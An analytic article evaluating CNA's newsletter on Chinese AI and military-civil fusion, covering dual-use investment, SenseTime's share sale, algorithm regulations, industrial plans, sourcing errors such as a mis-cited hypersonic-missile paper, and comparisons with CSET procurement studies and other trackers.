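Military-civil fusion is the PRC's policy of sharing technology, firms and people between the civilian economy and the armed forces. If the policy works, the armed forces can use a civilian laboratory's advances in drones or computer vision. An example is the swarm of tiny drones that researchers at Zhejiang University flew through a bamboo forest in 2022. Their article proposed uses such as disaster relief and biological studies. CNA checked the university's website and found that the project's leader, Gao Fei, had also done research for the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. This shows that a researcher at a civilian university may also work for the military, though it doesn't prove that the swarm was a military project.

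Issue 6 opens with a *Washington Post* investigation into foreign investment in Chinese "dual-use" firms, whose products have both civilian and military uses. American investors were funding companies in AI, semiconductors and other fields, and some of those companies had not publicly disclosed their links to the PLA. Dual-use technology often faced fewer restrictions on investment and exports than weapons did, so an investor could help the PLA without breaking any rules or even knowing it. The White House had held cabinet-level meetings on the problem but had no specific proposal.

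The drone maker DJI shows how hard it can be to classify a company. DJI said in 2020 that it had received no Chinese government investment, but the *Post* and the research group IPVM found four state-owned or state-run investors, one of which had pledged to promote partnerships between private firms and the military. DJI replied that its founders owned most of the company and that other shareholders did not help run it. Both accounts can be true, because a minority shareholder may have little say.

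A civilian product can also reach a battlefield without any fusion policy. At a Russian arms exhibition in August 2022, a robot dog carrying an anti-tank rocket launcher appeared to be a Chinese model that anyone could buy online for about $3,000. Such open sales make export controls difficult, but the robot's appearance at the exhibition is weak evidence that its manufacturer cooperated with an army.

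### SenseTime's share sale

SenseTime, a facial recognition company that was then China's largest AI firm, hoped to raise $750 million to $767 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. On 10 December 2021, the day it was due to set the share price, the US Treasury accused it of enabling human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang and barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and postponed the sale.

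SenseTime went ahead with its share offering on 20 December and raised $740 million, at most 4 percent less than it had wanted. Nine Chinese institutions bought about 67 percent of the shares on offer. The sanctions therefore hardly changed how much SenseTime raised, though they probably changed who bought the shares. The price rose 23 percent on 30 December, the first day of trading. A month later, SenseTime opened a computing centre in Shanghai that had cost 5.6 billion yuan (about $880 million). By August 2022, however, it was struggling to make a profit and had started selling a chess-playing robot to consumers.

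### Rules for algorithms

The PRC was meanwhile tightening its control over technology companies. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, products or news each user sees, took effect on 1 March 2022. They require companies to tell users about these algorithms, publish the basic principles behind them and let users opt out. Companies may not use algorithms to charge customers different prices based on their spending habits, and the rules also limit models that cause users to "become addicted or spend too much", according to CSET.

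Much of this resembles consumer protection rules in other countries, such as the protection of shoppers from unfair prices, but the provisions on news also help the Party decide what people read. A service that recommends news needs a licence, may not spread "fake news" and may only carry sources on a government list. An earlier plan for governing algorithms, which CNA covered in Issue 1, listed "ideological security" as a concern.

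The companies complied, at least formally. In August 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a list of 30 algorithms that companies had submitted, including ones from the shopping app Taobao and the social network Weibo. The published descriptions were short and gave each algorithm's purpose but few details of how it worked.

### The five-year plans

Issue 6 also covers two new industrial plans. The robotics plan projected that the industry's operating income would grow by an average of 20 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. It also called for breakthroughs in core components, such as the speed reducers and servomotors that move a robot's joints. The intelligent manufacturing plan set goals of digitising 70 percent of large manufacturers by 2025 and building 500 intelligent manufacturing facilities. A Beijing researcher told the Global Times that the industrial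 software and equipment used in China came mainly from foreign brands, which helps explain why the government wanted a plan.

Two further plans dealt with the wider economy. CNA reported in Issue 7 that one called for the core digital industries to grow from 7.8 percent of GDP in 2020 to 10 percent in 2025. The other, a plan for "informatization" covered in Issue 9, called for "notable advances" in AI research by 2023, a goal so vague that almost any progress would meet it. The numerical targets are easier to check, but they measure sales and adoption, so a factory could count as digitised while running entirely on foreign software.

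All these plans ended in 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has replaced the programme they belonged to. In its October 2025 proposals for the new plan, the Communist Party called for an "AI Plus" initiative to bring AI into industry, culture, public welfare and social governance. It also listed "embodied AI", which includes robots that use AI to act in the physical world, among the new sources of growth it wanted to develop.

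## How reliable the newsletter is and how it compares with other trackers

CNA gave sources for its stories, so they are fairly easy to check. Checking them turns up several small mistakes and one serious one, in a story about hypersonic missiles. It also shows that less of the newsletter came from Chinese-language material than a reader might expect.

### Where the stories came from

Issue 6 has 33 notes. Some documents appear in several of them, so the table also counts each document once.

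| Type of source | Notes | Separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language | 16 | 9 |
| PRC media in English | 3 | 3 |
| South China Morning Post (Hong Kong) | 5 | 5 |
| Western press and organisations | 9 | 9 |

Nearly half the notes cite a source in Chinese, and two of these also cite an article in English. But CNA used five notes for the new rules on algorithms and four for the intelligent manufacturing plan, so only about a third of the sources are in Chinese if each document is counted once.

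The mix of sources depends on the subject. CNA took both essays on future warfare from a Chinese-language PLA website and worked from the Chinese texts of the new plans and regulations. In the section on military and national security, however, five of the six notes cite Western sources. Both research stories came from the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper, and CNA didn't cite the underlying research for either. One was about an AI "prosecutor" in Shanghai that could supposedly file charges with more than 97 percent accuracy. The developers had trained it on 17,000 cases, and it covered only the city's eight most common crimes. CNA doesn't explain what counted as accurate. An English reader could have learned about as much about the research from the newspaper, but the newsletter added much more on PLA essays and government policy.

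The front page lists no sponsor, but the last page gives a federal contract number, so the US government paid for at least this issue.

### The contest to fool image classifiers

In Issue 4, CNA reported that seven of the 38 co-authors of a paper on fooling image-recognition software were from the PLA. That count matches the paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021), which lists 38 names, seven of them from the Army Engineering University of PLA, though one of the other names appears twice.

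The success rate is harder to confirm. CNA reported a best result of 90.69 percent, the share of altered pictures that fooled the software. Chen and colleagues report 95.14 percent in the first stage of the contest and 95.48 percent in the last, but they don't give the 90.69 figure. CNA may have taken it from another version of the paper.

In the contest's final stage, human judges scored the altered pictures on whether they still showed the same thing and how good they looked, so success rates didn't decide the contest. The runner-up had the lowest success rates of the top five teams in both earlier stages.

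CNA also left out the PLA researchers' result. All seven were on one team, which came fifth out of about a hundred, with a success rate of 78.38 percent in the final. The paper's other authors were the contest's organisers, from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, and the members of the other four leading teams. CNA suggested that the PLA could use such contests to learn how to defeat an enemy's image classifiers or protect its own. This is reasonable, but the paper is much better evidence that a PLA university was working on the problem than that the PLA was ahead.

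### The hypersonic missile story

The mistake in Issue 17 is more serious. CNA reported that researchers at the PLA Air Force Early Warning Academy had developed an AI that could predict the path of a hypersonic glide missile. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn in flight, so defenders have very little time to work out where one is going.

The story came from the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course of hypersonic missiles* (2022), which described a paper published on 30 April 2022 in the *Journal of Astronautics*. The paper's deep learning system uses data from early in a missile's flight to calculate its most probable later course. The system could run on a laptop and give a result within 15 seconds. An air defence system using the AI could respond with three minutes to spare, according to the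 newspaper.

CNA named the same journal but gave the title of a different paper, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), *3D tracking algorithm of hypersonic gliding target based on adaptive filtering*. *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, another journal, received that paper in June 2020 and published it in February 2022. CNA named this second journal in its source note under a table of the researchers' results. Both papers have a lead author named Zhang, which is probably why CNA merged them.

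The two papers deal with different problems. Tracking means estimating where a missile is now from imperfect radar readings, while prediction means estimating where it will be later. Prediction is usually harder because a small error in estimating the missile's current speed or direction becomes a large error in its predicted position a minute later. Adaptive filtering is an established family of statistical methods that needn't involve deep learning.

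CNA used its table of position and speed errors to support the claim that the AI could accurately predict a missile's path. If the source note is right, the table shows how well a different algorithm could track a missile, so it is not evidence for the prediction claim or the three-minute figure.

Both sets of results came from simulations. CNA made this clear for the table and used cautious words such as "reportedly" and "purported", but it left out a warning published in the South China Morning Post. A Beijing researcher on a military radar programme had told the newspaper that the hot, ionised gas around a hypersonic missile can distort radar and heat signals. A simulation can model this effect only as accurately as its designers understand it.

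### Care and carelessness

CNA's analysts were better at catching problems that took careful reading, especially in two languages. In Issue 4, they noticed that AutoFlight, a Shanghai company developing electric aircraft, said on its English website that it had decided not to supply defence customers for the time being, but didn't say so on the Chinese version. When the *New York Times* reported that Ethiopia was using Chinese-made drones supplied by the United Arab Emirates, CNA added that PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, had identified the model from satellite images.

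CNA pointed out a conflict between two statistics in Issue 1 but didn't explain it. A speaker at a Chinese AI congress put the country's 2020 AI market at 160.69 billion yuan, while a provincial report put the AI industry's revenue in Zhejiang alone at 269.343 billion yuan that year. The two figures probably rest on different definitions. Zhejiang is home to Alibaba, and counting all the revenue of companies that use AI would give a much larger total than counting only sales of AI products. Any figure for the size of China's AI industry is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

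Many of the slips look like the result of a short deadline. For example, CNA left out the fourth method of cognitive warfare in Issue 5, and in Issue 3 it dated the US blacklisting of SenseTime to 2020 in one item and 2019 in another.

In a third and more serious slip, Issue 3 described Wudao 2.0, developed by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University, as a "robot" that could write poetry and answer questions. It was a large AI model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. An article that CNA linked to compared it with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. Readers could easily have missed that Chinese researchers were already building the kind of system that would dominate the field a year later.

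### Are the PLA essays good evidence?

The essays on future war are the newsletter's most distinctive material, but any one of them may be personal opinion, propaganda or wishful thinking. An article in Issue 4, by a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposes that future forces supplement satellite navigation with quantum technology and signals from pulsars, stars that emit regular pulses. The proposal is interesting as a research agenda, but it doesn't show what Chinese forces were using in 2021.

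The reason to read the essays anyway is that readers can learn more from a large number of them, with their authors' institutions identified, than from any single one. CNA usually named the institution, which helps because a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, such as Chen Dongheng, is probably closer to the people who will write PLA doctrine than the officer in a Shanghai unit of the People's Armed Police who wrote the article on humans as the "decisive factor".

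When a theme recurs in the articles the newsletter covers, it is weaker evidence than it seems that PLA officers reached the same view independently, because editors may have asked for essays on that theme. Zeng Haiqing's article in Issue 3 and the article about termites in Issue 17 have titles that begin with nearly the same words, "Research the Military, Research War", which looks like a slogan or the name of a column. The article on adaptation in Issue 6 belonged to a series on the "winning mechanism". Such essays still show what the PLA wants its officers to think about.

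### What the PLA tried to buy

A better test of the essays is whether the PLA later tried to buy what they described. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's CSET studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public notices inviting companies to bid for work) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the notices in a larger collection, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

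Much of what they found resembles what the essays describe. PLA writers in Issue 17 expected software to merge reports from many sources and help commanders decide, and PLA buyers later asked for such systems. The essay on cognitive warfare in the same issue mentions deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), and the PLA requested tools to make and detect them. In one notice, the PLA sought a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which would be a first step towards the self-organising forces in the termite article.

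The essays were a decent guide to what the PLA would want a year or two later. This match is less impressive because many armed forces want faster decisions and better-coordinated drones, and because the writers and the buyers may have been following the same instructions from above.

An earlier CSET study of PLA purchasing, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The difference between 343 and 9,000 doesn't measure growth, because the earlier figure counts contracts and the later one counts requests, over a longer period and with a broad definition of AI that includes virtual reality and data management. A contract is also stronger evidence than a request, because a supplier has agreed to provide something.

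Procurement records can also name specific products, while the newsletter's essays mostly discuss "AI" and "algorithms" in general. Probasco and colleagues found requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In October 2025 Reuters reported that PLA tenders from that year also named DeepSeek. These requests are good evidence that parts of the PLA wanted to use a leading civilian model, but they don't show what the model was eventually used for or how well it worked.

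Probasco and colleagues likewise could not tell whether any of the 9,000 requests led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Their collection contains no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the projects were small and had to be finished in three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some of them to fail. The notices are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, so outside readers can't check CSET's quotations the way they can check CNA's story about hypersonic missiles.

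Essays are better at explaining why the PLA wants something and how officers think they should use it. CSET's description of the request to control 80 aircraft does not specify who would decide when the aircraft fire. The Army Command College researchers in Issue 7 argued about that kind of question, and other PLA writers gave different answers.

Official writers avoid some subjects. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision software partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample never gave this reason, and an officer writing in the armed forces' own newspaper might well hesitate to say so.

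### Translations and other newsletters

Three other projects cover some of the same topics. In *ChinAI*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about AI. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch* follows the Chinese armed forces.

| Tracker | How often | Main material | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
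| CNA's newsletter | Every two weeks | PLA essays, drones, AI policy and industry | From a paragraph to about a page per story |
| *ChinAI* | About weekly | Chinese articles and reports, mostly on civilian AI | Translations with commentary |
| DigiChina | Irregular | Laws, regulations and policy documents | Full translations and analysis |
| *PLA Watch* | Monthly | Developments across the PLA | Analysis of selected topics |
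| CSET's procurement studies | Occasional | Tenders and contracts | Long studies of thousands of records |

DigiChina is the better source for the exact wording of a rule. Issue 3 of CNA's newsletter summarised China's new Personal Information Protection Law in a paragraph and linked to DigiChina's English translation. *ChinAI* is more useful for following what Chinese engineers, companies and scholars think about AI, because its translations keep the author's argument and tone, which a summary mostly loses. But it covers far fewer texts at a time than CNA's newsletter.

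*PLA Watch* is the closest to CNA's newsletter in subject, though AI is only one of its topics. It comes out half as often, which leaves more time to check photographs and companies' claims. None of the three set out to summarise several PLA essays on AI and future war every two weeks, as CNA did in its later issues.

The newsletter's influence is hard to judge. CNA's own staff wrote the 2023 footnote in *Intersections* that cites it, so the footnote is not evidence of a wider readership. Citations would probably understate the newsletter's use, since a researcher who found a *PLA Daily* article through CNA's endnotes would normally cite the article itself.
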